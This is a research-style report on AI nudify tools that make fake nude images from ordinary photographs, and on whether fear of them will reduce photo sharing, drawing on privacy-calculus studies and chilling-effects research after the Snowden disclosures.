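# Will Cheap AI Manipulation of Personal Photos Change What People Share Online?

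## How an ordinary photograph became a risk

A synthetic intimate image is a nude or sexual picture of a real person, produced or altered with AI, that is made or shared without that person's consent. Most people know it as a deepfake nude. The easiest way to make one is with a nudify tool: an app, website or chatbot that turns an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The original picture is called the source photograph, and it is usually not intimate. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a yearbook photo and a social media post as typical examples. If a pupil copies a classmate's picture from the school football team's page and runs it through a nudify site, the team picture is the source photograph, and the result is a synthetic intimate image even if the pupil never shows it to anyone.

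Newspapers often call these images "deepfake pornography". Ding and colleagues note that activists object to the phrase because "pornography" falsely implies that the person in the picture consented.

Self-disclosure means making information about oneself available to others. Here, that information is mostly one's face and body in pictures, such as a profile picture, a holiday album or a clip of a dance routine. Self-withdrawal means removing or holding back such information, for example by deleting the holiday album, showing the next one only to close friends, turning away from the camera or closing the account. Dienlin and Metzger paired the two terms in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for SNSs* (social network sites), pointing out that most earlier studies had looked only at disclosure and so missed actions such as deleting posts. Someone who counts only new posts would see no change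 in a girl who posts as often as ever but has deleted three years of old pictures.

Norms depend on what people believe about others in their group, so a common habit is not necessarily a norm. Descriptive norms are what people believe others in their group do. For example, a fourteen-year-old may think that most girls in her year keep their accounts private. Injunctive norms are what people believe others approve of or blame. The same girl may expect her friends to say she should have known better if her account is public and somebody fakes a nude of her. She can hold either belief without the other, and she can be wrong about both.

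### From photo editing to the upload button

Faked nudes of real people are older than generative AI. Popova's *Reading out of context* describes fan communities whose members used image software to put a celebrity's face on a porn performer's body, often editing the picture so heavily that it showed a fictional character more than the actor. Making these images took skill, and the subjects were mostly famous.

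Noelle Martin, a law student from Perth in Western Australia, searched for her name when she was 18 and found her face on the bodies of pornographic actresses. Someone had taken the photographs from her social media accounts. In CBS News' *Completely horrifying, dehumanizing, degrading*, she describes herself as "literally a nobody", with no former partner who might have done it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 771*, she had found doctored stills by 2012 and found deepfake videos of herself in 2017. Ordinary photographs were therefore already a risk by 2012, but only for people who had attracted someone with the skill and patience to misuse them.

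The AI versions began in December 2017, when Reddit users posted nude images of women celebrities that they had made with a face-swapping model. The method then required technical knowledge and many pictures of the target, which is one reason the targets were celebrities.

A $50 desktop program released in June 2019 removed both obstacles. Vice tested it for *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman With a Single Click* and found that it installed like any other application and worked from a single photograph. The anonymous programmer had trained it on more than 10,000 nude photos of women, and it could produce only female nudes, adding a vulva even when the picture was of a man. The results were passable with sharp, well-lit swimwear pictures but often poor when the angle or clothing was unusual. The developers withdrew the program four days after its launch, writing that "the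 probability that people will misuse it is too high," according to BBC News' *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*.

Its successors produced better images. From 2022, developers could download capable image models for free and build on them. Santiago Lakatos of the network-analysis company Graphika told Fortune (2023) that the results now looked realistic, while earlier deepfakes had often been blurry. ICMEC Australia, a child-protection organisation, judged in *Understanding nudify apps* (2025) that most viewers would find the latest output convincingly real.

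The table shows what people have needed to use each method. The first three rows are based on Vice's reporting. In the last row, the time comes from Ding and colleagues, and the prices come from *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study of the market by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation.

| Method | Skill | Photographs of the person | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
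| Manual photo editing | Practised editor | One | Several minutes | Software and labour |
| Face-swap model, late 2017 | Considerable technical expertise | Hundreds | Days | An expensive graphics card |
| Desktop program, June 2019 | None | One | About 30 seconds | $50, or free with a large watermark |
| Nudify sites, 2025–26 | None | One | Minutes | First few images free, then roughly $0.10 to $1 each |

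The biggest change is in how many people can turn a clothed portrait into a nude. This once required skill at editing photographs, but now anyone who can upload a file can do it. Speed per picture has changed less. If Vice's estimate in the first row is right, a skilled editor could already do the work in several minutes. The face-swaps of 2017 were slower than manual editing and needed far more photographs, though they could produce video, which a photo editor could not.

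People who want many images of the same person can also take a more laborious route and adapt an open image model to reproduce that person. This takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes of computing. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 such custom models available for public download, with nearly 15 million downloads in total since November 2022. In a sample of 2,000 that they examined, 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Having 20 photographs in public once implied that someone was a public figure, but plenty of people now post that many from one holiday.

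### The market for nudify tools

ISD searched the open web in March 2026 and found 181 websites that let a user upload a picture of a real person and receive a sexualised image or video. Together the sites drew an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the largest drew more than 9 million. A person who tries three sites is presumably counted three times, and the figures don't measure how many images were made. But ISD looked only at sites that ordinary search engines can find, and it expects the real total to be substantially larger. Graphika had counted 24 million monthly visitors to 34 providers in 2023. The two lists differ too much to calculate a growth rate, but the market has clearly not shrunk.

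Prices are low enough for a teenager to afford. Sites typically give away one to five images, then sell credits at $0.10 to $0.50 per image or subscriptions at $10 to $20 a month. Elsewhere, ISD puts the lowest price at about $1 per image. Kaylee Williams, a doctoral candidate at Columbia Journalism School, found much the same in *There Are No Limits!* (2025), a content analysis of 29 undressing apps. According to Bernard (2025), in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps*, 26 of the 29 offered a free trial or a free tier.

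Both studies describe products designed for men to use on pictures of women. ISD's researchers found marketing copy about undressing "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends", illustrated almost entirely with female bodies. Every app in Williams's sample could produce sexual images of women, but only 12 could do so for men. The others put female anatomy on a man's picture, much as the 2019 program had. One app listed its feature for men under "gay section", which suggests that its makers assumed the user would be a man. All but one of the 29 apps had a privacy policy, but these policies were meant to protect the user rather than the person pictured, typically by promising that the operator would soon delete the finished images.

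Williams's sample probably makes the market look better than it is. She began with 101 candidates and, for sound ethical and legal reasons, discarded any app that did not require users or subjects to be adults. ISD did not apply this filter. Of the 163 sites it could reach from the United Kingdom, two verified age, 61 asked the visitor to click "yes", and 100 did neither. By excluding tools with no age rule, Williams therefore left out a large part of what a schoolchild would find.

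Nudify sites are easy to find. ISD traced how people reached the ten most popular ones, which received 161 million visits in three months. Slightly more than half were direct visits, which usually means that people already knew the address. A quarter came from search engines and 16% from links on other websites. Social media accounted for less than 4%, but that was still 5.8 million visits, mostly from mainstream platforms, with YouTube sending the most. ICMEC Australia found that 70% of the top 20 results for "nudify apps" on a popular search engine encouraged use. All six chatbots that ISD tried refused to supply a list.

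Users also recruit one another. About two thirds of the apps in Williams's sample gave discounts or credits to people who brought in others, and the operators of one large site in ISD's survey claim to have paid promoters more than $2.6 million in commissions. This matters when judging how likely a photograph is to be misused, because someone who isn't looking for a tool may still get a link from a friend with a financial reason to send it.

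Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found that 18 of 46 apps tested from Apple's store and 20 of 49 from Google's could undress women in photos. ISD still found such apps in both stores in March 2026, but the same search terms turned up none in June, so the two companies seem to have acted against the openly advertised ones. Other apps can be misused in the same way. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) tested 155 face-swap apps, the kind people download to make funny pictures with friends, by trying to put an AI-generated face on an AI-generated nude body. In 70% of them, no technical safeguard prevented this. None of the apps studied was presented as a nudify tool. General chatbots can also be used this way. In December 2025, users of X had its built-in assistant, Grok, sexualise thousands of photographs of women.

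In 109,972 public posts from more than 30 platforms, ISD found that some people do this for sexual gratification, but a wish to humiliate or control the woman in the picture also came up repeatedly. One user asked for images of a teacher to endanger her job. Another wanted to post a fake nude in a woman's group chat because she was already in a fragile state. Forty-five posts named "my girlfriend" as the target and 30 named "my ex". Those counts are tiny for so large a collection, and people who post requests on anonymous boards are hardly typical of everyone who uses the tools, so the counts can't be used to estimate proportions. But they show that some of the people uploading photographs know the victim, who may have trusted them with the pictures.

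### What this does to the old advice

When the main danger was that somebody would leak a real intimate picture, the obvious precaution was not to take one, or at least not to send it. That advice puts the burden on the wrong person, but it asked people to give up only one narrow category of picture, which few others ever needed to see.

Avoiding nude photos is no longer enough protection. When the 2019 program appeared, Katelyn Bowden, who ran an organisation against revenge porn, told Vice that anyone could now become a victim "without ever having taken a nude photo". This was a slight exaggeration at the time, since the program worked poorly on many pictures and its makers soon withdrew it, but by 2026 it was true. ISD concludes that most of the tools need only a picture of the person, so having one's face online is enough to put one at risk. Some sites claim more realistic results from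 photographs that show more of the body, which suggests that clothing may still affect the quality of a fake, though it doesn't prevent someone from making one.

The equivalent precaution today would be to have no clear picture of one's face anywhere that another person could copy it. That is much more demanding, because it covers staff pages, dating profiles, club newsletters and friends' wedding albums, and other people take and post several of these pictures. Few people could follow such advice completely, but many could follow it in part by posting less or to fewer people. Whether they are doing so is an empirical question.

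Whether people are sharing less is easy to confuse with three other questions. The first is whether posting less remains a private precaution or becomes a norm, which may make a girl with a public account look reckless to her friends. The second is who loses out. People who don't post photographs can lose customers, contact with friends or just fun, and women will probably lose more than men because the makers of these tools built them around women's bodies. The third is whether posting less protects anybody. A single usable picture is enough to make a fake nude, so millions of women could post less, and their daughters could grow up thinking this normal, without any drop in the number of fakes.

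## The privacy calculus: what it predicts and how well it has held up

The privacy calculus is a model in which people disclose something about themselves when they expect the benefits to outweigh the loss of privacy. It is one of the most common explanations of what people post online, and a starting point for predicting whether nudify tools will make them show less of themselves.

In 1977 Laufer and Wolfe described a "calculus of behavior", in which people weigh the future consequences of revealing something. They can't know these consequences, so they guess from experience and intuition. Culnan and Armstrong named this trade-off the "privacy calculus" in 1999. According to Dienlin and Metzger, Culnan and Armstrong found that customers with greater privacy concerns were less willing to provide their data when nobody had explicitly promised to handle it with care.

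In 2006, Dinev and Hart divided the privacy calculus into four beliefs. *Perceived Risks and Benefits of Online Self-Disclosure* (Bauer and Schiffinger, 2016) lists them as expected benefits, trust that others will handle the information safely, the belief that disclosure is risky, and concern about losing privacy. Krasnova and colleagues applied the model to social networks in 2010 and found that Facebook profiles were less complete among users who saw more risk and more complete among those who got more out of the site.

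### The model as a formula

Researchers usually measure these beliefs on questionnaire scales, but the reasoning fits on one line. A person shares a photograph if

B > p × S + C

Here B is the benefit the person expects, p is the probability that sharing will lead to a particular harm, S is the severity of that harm, and C is the total of all other drawbacks, such as the time sharing takes or the data the platform collects. The person therefore shares as long as p is below the break-even probability, (B − C) / S.

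All four quantities are the person's own estimates, so a news story about fakes at a nearby school can reduce posting even if the number of fakes hasn't changed, and an increase that nobody hears about will have no effect. p should include only the risk that sharing adds, which may be tiny for someone who already has fifty usable pictures online.

Maya and Ellen are invented examples, and the numbers are illustrative. Both women have public accounts full of photographs of themselves, and both fear that someone will make a fake intimate image of them. Maya is a make-up artist who finds most of her customers through her account. It is worth 50 points a year to her, and she rates the harm of a fake at 1,000 points. Ellen teaches in a primary school and posts for fun. Her account is worth 20 points a year to her, but she rates the harm of a fake at 2,000 points because she thinks it could end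 her career. For each woman, the other drawbacks of having the account come to 10 points.

| Yearly probability of a fake because of the account | Maya's balance (50 − 10 − 1,000p) | Ellen's balance (20 − 10 − 2,000p) | Who keeps sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +39 | +8 | Both |
| 0.4% | +36 | +2 | Both |
| 1% | +30 | −10 | Maya |
| 3% | +10 | −50 | Maya |
| 5% | −10 | −90 | Neither |

Ellen stops posting when the probability reaches 0.5%, and Maya stops at 4%. Maya's limit is eight times as high because she fears the harm half as much and has four times as much to lose by stopping. When the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, both women have more reason to worry, but neither changes what she does. People can therefore grow more afraid and still post as much as before. How far posting falls across a population depends on how many people were already close to their break-even point.

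Ellen can also make her account private. Suppose the probability is 1%, and she believes that going private would cut it to 0.1% and keep 16 of her 20 points. Her balance would be 16 − 10 − 2 = 4, which is better than staying public (−10) or closing the account (0). If she believes this, she will go private, even though she may be wrong about how much protection the setting gives her.

### Adding self-withdrawal

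Dienlin and Metzger built this kind of response into the model. They used an October 2012 survey by the research firm GfK of 1,156 American adults, who were representative of the country's Facebook users and had an average age of 47. The survey measured self-disclosure with statements such as "I have put a lot of information about myself in my Facebook profile", and self-withdrawal by asking whether people had ever taken steps such as untagging photos or making their profile unsearchable. Dienlin and Metzger also added privacy self-efficacy, a predictor that earlier versions of the model had lacked. It refers to people's confidence that they can protect themselves with the site's settings.

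Each coefficient below is the difference in behaviour, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in one predictor when the other two stay the same.

| Predictor | Self-disclosure | Self-withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | .57 | .02 (not significant) |
| Privacy concerns | −.23 | .45 |
| Privacy self-efficacy | .03 (not significant) | .27 |

People who got a lot out of Facebook posted a lot, and worried people posted somewhat less. But worry was linked about twice as strongly to withdrawal as to disclosure, so counting new posts would capture only the weaker part of worried people's response. The result for self-efficacy suggests that some worried people do nothing because they aren't confident using the settings.

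The near-zero coefficient between benefits and withdrawal may be specific to this survey. *Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 studies of the privacy calculus published between 2018 and 2023. A few of these looked at privacy management, such as deleting posts or adjusting settings, and all six that tested for a link between benefits and privacy management found one.

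Respondents took the survey only once, so it can't show whether worry led to withdrawal. Some people may have started worrying after they had to untag an embarrassing photo. The survey was also about online privacy in general, and it took place nearly seven years before the nudify program of June 2019.

### What the pooled studies found

*Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcılar, 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. People with more privacy concerns shared less information and took more protective measures, but they were about as likely as others to use social networks. These findings held across gender. If fear of fakes works like other privacy concerns, people will mostly stay on the platforms but share less and protect themselves more.

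Across 37 studies, the pooled correlation between privacy concern and sharing was small, at −.13. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 54% of the more worried half of the population share less than the median person, compared with 46% of the less worried half.

Bauer and Schiffinger pooled 38 studies and included only disclosure to a crowd, such as posting on a profile. Their results are therefore more relevant to publicly posted photographs than studies of what people tell a company. Expected benefits had the strongest correlation with disclosure, at .30, followed by trust at .19. The correlations for risk beliefs (−.10) and privacy concerns (−.06) were weaker.

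The correlations show that posting is more strongly related to expected benefits than to perceived risks, but not that people think the benefits outweigh the risks. The results also varied widely between studies, and Bauer and Schiffinger excluded research on dating, health and sexual orientation, where people may have the most to fear.

Teenagers may be an exception, but the evidence on benefits is too imprecise to tell. Sun, Ghazali and Abdul (2026), in *Risky online self-disclosure in adolescents*, pooled 13 studies with 41,521 participants and found no significant overall effect of either benefits (r = .37) or costs (r = .11). The estimate for benefits rests on three studies whose results differ so much that the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to almost perfectly positive.

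A bigger problem is that the factors labeled "costs" and "benefits" don't measure what a teenager thinks might go wrong or right if she posts a picture. The "costs" were depression, anxiety, negative emotion, narcissism, peer influence, age and gender, and the "benefits" were parental support, positive emotion and sensation seeking. Most of the participants also came from studies of what happens after risky disclosure, such as cyberbullying. Fewer than 4,000 were in studies of what predicts such disclosure. The analysis would therefore look much the same whether or not the model is right about teenagers.

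### Women, men and personal photographs

Most of this research concerns personal information in general. *More Photos From Me to Thee* is closer to the subject, because it asked 473 Dutch Facebook users aged 18 to 25 (294 women and 179 men) whether they intended to keep posting photographs that included themselves.

For both sexes, the strongest predictor was the wish to present oneself well (.38 for women and .40 for men). Communication with friends also mattered (.17 and .35), as did habit (.30 and .23). The belief that their friends posted such photographs, a descriptive norm (.18), and trust in Facebook's ability to protect their data (.16) were significant only among the women.

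The study found no significant difference when it tested directly whether the coefficients differed by sex, so it doesn't establish that women follow their friends more than men do. A predictor can be significant in one group and not in the other just because one group is larger, as the women's was here. The result for trust is especially fragile, since it became significant only after the study dropped a second measure of trust from the model. The students who recruited the respondents also started from their own social networks, and 79% of the sample had a bachelor's degree.

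The study didn't include a measure of risk among its predictors, so it can't show whether fear reduces photo sharing. It does show that habit matters, which a pure privacy calculus doesn't account for. Someone who posts every Saturday night without thinking about it will not weigh the risks and benefits again each time the news gets worse.

The descriptive norm is easier to fit into the model. If a woman's friends stop posting, she has fewer pictures to respond to and less reason to post her own, so B falls. An injunctive norm would work through C. Suppose Ellen's colleagues come to regard public accounts as reckless, and their disapproval adds 12 points to C. C is now 22 and B is still 20, so she stops posting even if the probability of a fake is zero. A norm that began as a response to nudify tools could therefore outlast the threat. The Dutch survey can't confirm this, because respondents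 were asked about pressure to post, and few felt any.

### The privacy paradox

In 2001 Barry Brown of Hewlett-Packard noticed that people who worried about their privacy still gave it up for supermarket loyalty points, and called this "something of a 'privacy paradox'". The term now covers any gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. If the strongest version of the paradox is true, concern has no relation to behaviour, and news about nudify tools would upset people without changing what they post.

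Yu and colleagues reached that conclusion in a 2020 meta-analysis. Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, reran their statistical model and found that the figures behind it were wrong. One was impossible for a model of that kind, and another was ten times too small. They also objected to the logic, since failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. Yu and colleagues' own data contained a weak but significant correlation between concern and disclosure (−.06), and a larger one between perceived risk and disclosure (−.17).

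Dienlin and Sun used an illustrative cutoff, treating any correlation between −.05 and .05 as too small to matter. The 95% confidence interval from Baruh and colleagues (−.18 to −.07) lies entirely outside that range, but the interval from Yu and colleagues (−.12 to −.01) overlaps it. People with more privacy concern therefore probably share less, but the relation may be too weak to matter much in practice.

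A person can worry and keep posting without being inconsistent. At a probability of 3%, Maya has good reason to be frightened, but sharing is still worthwhile for her. But this defence can explain any choice, because one can always imagine a benefit large enough to justify it.

A fair test has to measure benefits and concerns separately and check whether the difference between them predicts disclosure. *Getting the Privacy Calculus Right* (Kezer, Dienlin and Baruh, 2022) did this with three existing datasets of 344, 561 and 1,131 people. In all three, people disclosed more when their expected benefits exceeded their concerns. In two, people who scored high on both also disclosed more than people who scored low on both, which suggests that a strong reason to post can override a strong fear. Tobias Dienlin co-wrote much of the work that defends the calculus, but this is less worrying because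 the meta-analysis by Baruh and colleagues, which he did not work on, points the same way.

Even so, people may not be weighing costs and benefits deliberately. Kezer and colleagues review evidence that privacy decisions are often automatic or emotional, and that people underestimate bad outcomes and prefer to leave things as they are. *It's now or never!* (2021) adds that users see possible harm as distant but expect the benefits immediately. If Ellen gives a future fake only half its proper weight, her break-even probability doubles from 0.5% to 1%. The preference for leaving things as they are also applies to old albums, so people may become more careful about new pictures but never delete those from 2016.

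### Resignation

Some people keep sharing because they think caution is pointless. Researchers call this privacy fatigue, apathy or cynicism. Kezer and colleagues distinguish it from cases where the benefits are so high that people never think about the risk. People who think caution is pointless recognize the risk but suppress their concern because they see no workable alternative.

For ordinary photographs, resignation may even be reasonable. A student whose face is already on her school's website, her football club's page and twenty friends' accounts might judge that her chance of becoming a target is 2% if she posts and 1.9% if she doesn't. Only the difference of 0.1 percentage points counts in the formula, so even if she is terrified, she gains almost nothing by not posting. The calculus therefore predicts that her fear will have little effect on her posting, which is also what a believer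 in the privacy paradox would expect.

Someone who fears nudify tools but doubts that posting less would help may post as much as someone who has never heard of them, so records of posting can't tell the two apart. A survey would have to measure both how worried people are and how much they think posting less would help. Researchers who measured only worry might find a weak link with behaviour and wrongly conclude that the fear was shallow.

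### Intentions, changing concerns and mismatched measures

Much of the evidence concerns what people intend to do. In the review by Peng and colleagues, 71 of the 119 studies measured intention or willingness to disclose, and only 32 examined disclosure itself. The review cites an earlier estimate that intentions explain 28% of the variation in behaviour. It also cites Baruh and colleagues, who found that privacy concerns have a stronger negative relation with intended disclosure than with actual disclosure. Studies of intention are therefore likely to overstate how much posting falls, even though people who say they will post fewer pictures may well mean it. Many measures of behaviour are also limited because they rely on people's own accounts of what they did.

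A correlation of −.13 means that worried people tend to share less than relaxed people. But the worried people may always have been more private, in which case a relaxed person who became worried would not necessarily share less. To predict the effect of nudify tools, we need to know whether the same person shares less after becoming more afraid, which requires following people over time.

Dienlin, Masur and Trepte (2021), in *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, surveyed 1,403 people in Germany three times, six months apart. When people were more concerned than usual, they shared slightly less than usual. Lasting differences in personality can't explain this link, as they could in a single survey, although something else that changed at the same time could. Concern had no detectable effect on how much people shared six months later, so the study doesn't support the idea that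 a single scare leads to lasting withdrawal. But everyday changes in concern are probably much milder than the alarm of learning that somebody has made fake nudes of girls in one's own class.

Peng and colleagues found a significant link between costs and disclosure in 95 of the 119 studies. That count makes the model look stronger than it is, since a study with thousands of participants can find a significant effect too small to notice in daily life. In 16 of the 24 studies that found no significant link, the measure of cost didn't match the kind of disclosure measured. For example, a study might ask about worries over both data collection and other people, but measure only what participants shared with other people. Only about a quarter of the studies that found a link had such a mismatch.

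The review also cites work by Masur showing that questions about a specific concern predict behaviour better than questions about privacy in general. The fear that someone will turn a holiday photo into a fake nude is very specific, so its relation to posting holiday photos could be stronger than −.13.

Few studies have measured anything like it, though. Of the 62 studies in the review that used privacy concerns as the cost, 39 measured only concerns about people's data, such as its collection, misuse or unauthorised access. Only 13 also included concerns about other people. Worrying about a boy in your class is different from worrying about an advertiser. None of the 119 studies looked at disclosure by others, such as a friend posting a group photo from a party, so the evidence covers only what people decide to share about themselves.

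### What to expect for photographs

Applied to nudify tools, the model predicts that people will limit what others can see more than they will stop posting. They would make accounts private, untag themselves and take down albums, but most would stay on the platforms. The change should be greatest among people like Ellen, who get little from a public account and have a lot to fear. Women have more reason than men to fear a fake, but women who earn a living from their pictures may keep posting at a level of risk that would make others stop.

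The pooled correlations give a rough idea of how large the change could be. If fear of fakes raised everyone's privacy concern by one standard deviation, which would be a big shift, self-disclosure would fall by 0.06 standard deviations on Bauer and Schiffinger's estimate, or 0.13 on Baruh and colleagues'. This generously assumes that the correlations are entirely causal. Someone at the median for posting would drop to what used to be the 48th or 45th percentile, or to the 41st with Dienlin and Metzger's coefficient of −.23. Their coefficient for self-withdrawal, .45, would move someone from the median to the 67th percentile on that measure, but it comes from a single survey.

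It is therefore reasonable to expect posting to fall by about a tenth of a standard deviation across the population, and withdrawal to rise by clearly more. The true effect could be larger because the fear is so specific and the harm so severe, or smaller because of habit, resignation and the fact that part of the correlation probably isn't causal.

A small average effect could still include large changes for a few people. In the formula each person has a threshold, so sharing might fall slightly overall because a minority take everything down while the majority carry on as before. A study needs about 460 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation this small (−.13), and one with 200 would miss it more often than not.

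## Chilling effects: lessons from surveillance and legal threats

Research on chilling effects comes closer than surveys of privacy concern to showing what happens when one piece of alarming news reaches millions of people at once. A chilling effect occurs when people give up a lawful and valued activity because they fear that harm may follow. An especially well-studied case began on June 6, 2013, when newspapers started publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting user data from nine technology companies, including Google and Facebook.

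### Fear and conformity

The classic account of chilling effects comes from American free speech law. Schauer (1978) argued in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* that people hold back from lawful speech because the legal system is uncertain. Laws can be vague, courts make mistakes, and even a successful defence costs money. Suppose a reporter has a true story about a corrupt builder but can't be sure of proving it in court. She could legally print it, but she drops it because her newspaper couldn't survive losing a lawsuit. Schauer distinguished this from the deterrence that lawmakers intend, as when a libel law stops a newspaper from printing a lie.

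Fear of punishment can't explain why people also avoid things that nobody gets prosecuted for, so the legal scholar Daniel Solove extended the theory to surveillance. He argued, according to Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), that people who think the state is collecting information about them may censor themselves because they fear embarrassment, leaks or a reputation as a deviant. He compared the result to pollution, because it affects a whole society as well as the people under surveillance.

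Jonathon Penney later came to think both theories were too narrow. In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), he argues that people in uncertain situations follow whatever social norm seems to apply. Sometimes this means keeping quiet, but more often it means saying or doing something more conventional. *The Conforming Effect* (Kaminski and Witnov, 2015) had already brought social psychology into the legal debate about surveillance.

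The two accounts make different predictions about photographs. Suppose Priya, who is 17, hears that somebody has faked nudes of a girl at another school. If fear drives her behaviour, she will post less when she thinks the same could happen to her. If Penney's later theory is right, she will look at what other girls are doing, and if they have made their accounts private, she may do so too, even if she thinks the risk is tiny. If they are still posting beach pictures, she may carry on, or choose a group shot in which she looks like everyone else. A researcher who only counts missing pictures would overlook a switch to group shots.

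The conformity theory is harder to test because researchers can nearly always find a norm that fits what people did. For a fair test, they would have to measure what Priya thinks her friends do and approve of, and do so before she changes her behaviour.

### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

Schauer thought the assumptions about human behaviour behind the theory of chilling effects were "most likely unprovable", because nobody can observe what people would have said without the threat. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance partly because it found the plaintiffs' fears "too speculative". The Snowden disclosures four months later allowed researchers to compare behaviour before and after a known date.

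Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Together they had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He used an interrupted time series, which estimates a trend before an event and checks whether the level or the trend changes afterwards:

Views = b₀ + b₁ × (month) + b₂ × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + b₃ × (months since the disclosures) + error

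Here b₀ is the starting level and b₁ is the existing monthly trend. The coefficients of interest are b₂, the immediate jump or fall, and b₃, the change in the trend. Comparing only the average views before and after June 2013 would give a fall of about 19%, but that could reflect a decline already under way.

With all 48 articles included, views fell immediately by about a third and then resumed their upward trend. But two wars in Gaza had sharply raised views of the article on Hamas, which reached 1.2 million in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. When Penney removed that article, the immediate fall shrank to 24%, but the trend reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. The evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends on leaving out one article. Penney had a good reason to leave it out, but the spike also shows that readers who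 badly wanted to know about the war looked it up despite the surveillance, much as the privacy calculus would predict when the benefits rise.

Penney also ran the analysis on articles that should not have worried anyone.

| Articles | Immediate change in June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism-related topics (without Hamas) | −24% | Yes |
| 30 of these that raters found most privacy-sensitive | −26% | Yes |
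| Domestic security agencies and related topics | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | −2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

The fall for domestic security articles is uncomfortably large, but it shrinks to 7% when Penney corrects for the tendency of one month's error to resemble the last. The fall for the most sensitive articles is still 25% after that correction. Depending on the model, traffic to the most sensitive articles fell by 7 to 18 percentage points more than traffic to the security articles. This difference is probably a better measure of the chilling effect than the headline fall of 25% to 30%, because something also reduced traffic across the whole site that month.

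### Searches that might cause trouble

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) tracked Google searches for 282 terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. They asked almost 6,000 people to rate one term each, including on how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government or with a friend. They then tested whether searches for sensitive terms fell relative to other terms after the disclosures, using a model that gave each term, country and week its own baseline.

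Google reports searches on a scale from 0 to 100, and the terms averaged 13. Searches for terms with an above-average chance of causing trouble with the government fell by 3.3 points in the United States and 1.9 points elsewhere. Marthews and Tucker describe the overall fall as roughly 10%. *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014) includes an earlier summary in which Tucker put the American fall at about 5%, so the size of the estimate isn't very stable. Tucker had expected no effect, while her co-author, who ran a privacy advocacy group, had expected one.

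The ratings for trouble with a friend matter more for photographs, because fakes often come from people the victim knows. American searches for these personally sensitive terms (Tucker's example was "eating disorder") did not fall significantly, while searches in the other ten countries fell by a small but statistically significant half a point. The Americans seem to have reacted to the specific threat in the news, the government, without becoming more private in general. If people react to nudify tools in the same way, they will hold back pictures of themselves but keep posting their opinions and location.

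### What people say they would do

Penney also compared different kinds of threat directly in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017). In March 2014, 1,212 American internet users answered questions about several imagined situations, including a vague law against online harassment and a legal notice about something they had posted. The questions about sharing covered content people had made themselves, including digital photos.

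| Imagined situation | Less likely to speak or write about certain topics | Less likely to share their own content | More careful about what they say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving a legal notice personally | 75% | 72% | 81% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 60% | 78% |
| A vague law against online harassment | 39% | 34% | 69% |
| A friend posts about receiving a legal notice | Not reported | Not reported | 76% |
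| Surveillance by an internet company | Not reported | Not reported | 61% |

In the survey, a threat to a friend made people almost as careful as a threat to themselves. This is the survey's most useful result for predicting what happens in a school, where a girl's classmates may hear about a fake photo of her within hours.

Penney found that women and men reacted equally to government surveillance, but women reacted more strongly to a personal legal notice. When a randomly chosen man and woman gave different answers, the woman was more deterred from speaking or writing about 60% of the time (gamma = 0.19) and from sharing her own content about 55% of the time (gamma = 0.09). Women were also more careful about what they said when a friend received the notice (gamma = 0.18). Women may therefore be more sensitive to threats that single out a person, although the difference is too small to predict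 much about any individual.

Younger people were slightly more deterred by government surveillance and by the vague law, but no less willing than older people to share their own content after receiving a personal notice. Penney suggests that a vague threat leaves people guessing whether it will affect them, and that younger people are more likely to think it will. People who receive a personal notice don't have to guess. If this is right, teenagers may react more than adults to general news about nudify tools, while people of all ages may react similarly when somebody targets them.

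The percentages deserve little weight. In the survey, 60% of respondents said that government surveillance would make them less likely to share their own content. They were asked to imagine this surveillance, but they were already living with it, since the survey took place nine months after the first Snowden stories. When the Pew Research Center (2015) asked Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes what they had actually done, 15% said they had changed how they used social media "a great deal" or "somewhat". The questions differ, but a gap this wide suggests that answers about imagined scenarios greatly exaggerate how much people change.

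### How solid is the evidence?

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, so some of the fall in readership after the Snowden disclosures in June may have been a return to normal. Articles about bridges would not show the same rise and fall. The Snowden story may also have drawn readers away from other subjects without frightening them.

Marthews and Tucker can partly rule out other explanations for the drop in searches. The search terms they studied covered many subjects, so no single event should have affected searches for all of them. They found no similar change around the same date in 2012, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. The drop in US searches was about as large when they looked only at the five weeks on either side of the disclosures. Their results also held when they controlled for the number of news stories about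 Snowden and the NSA, but that control wouldn't capture fading interest in the Boston bombing.

Another objection is that Penney counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) made this point while praising his methods. The move to phones could explain a long decline in views of the terrorism articles. It explains less well a sudden drop, or why the trend for the domestic security articles did not change in the same way.

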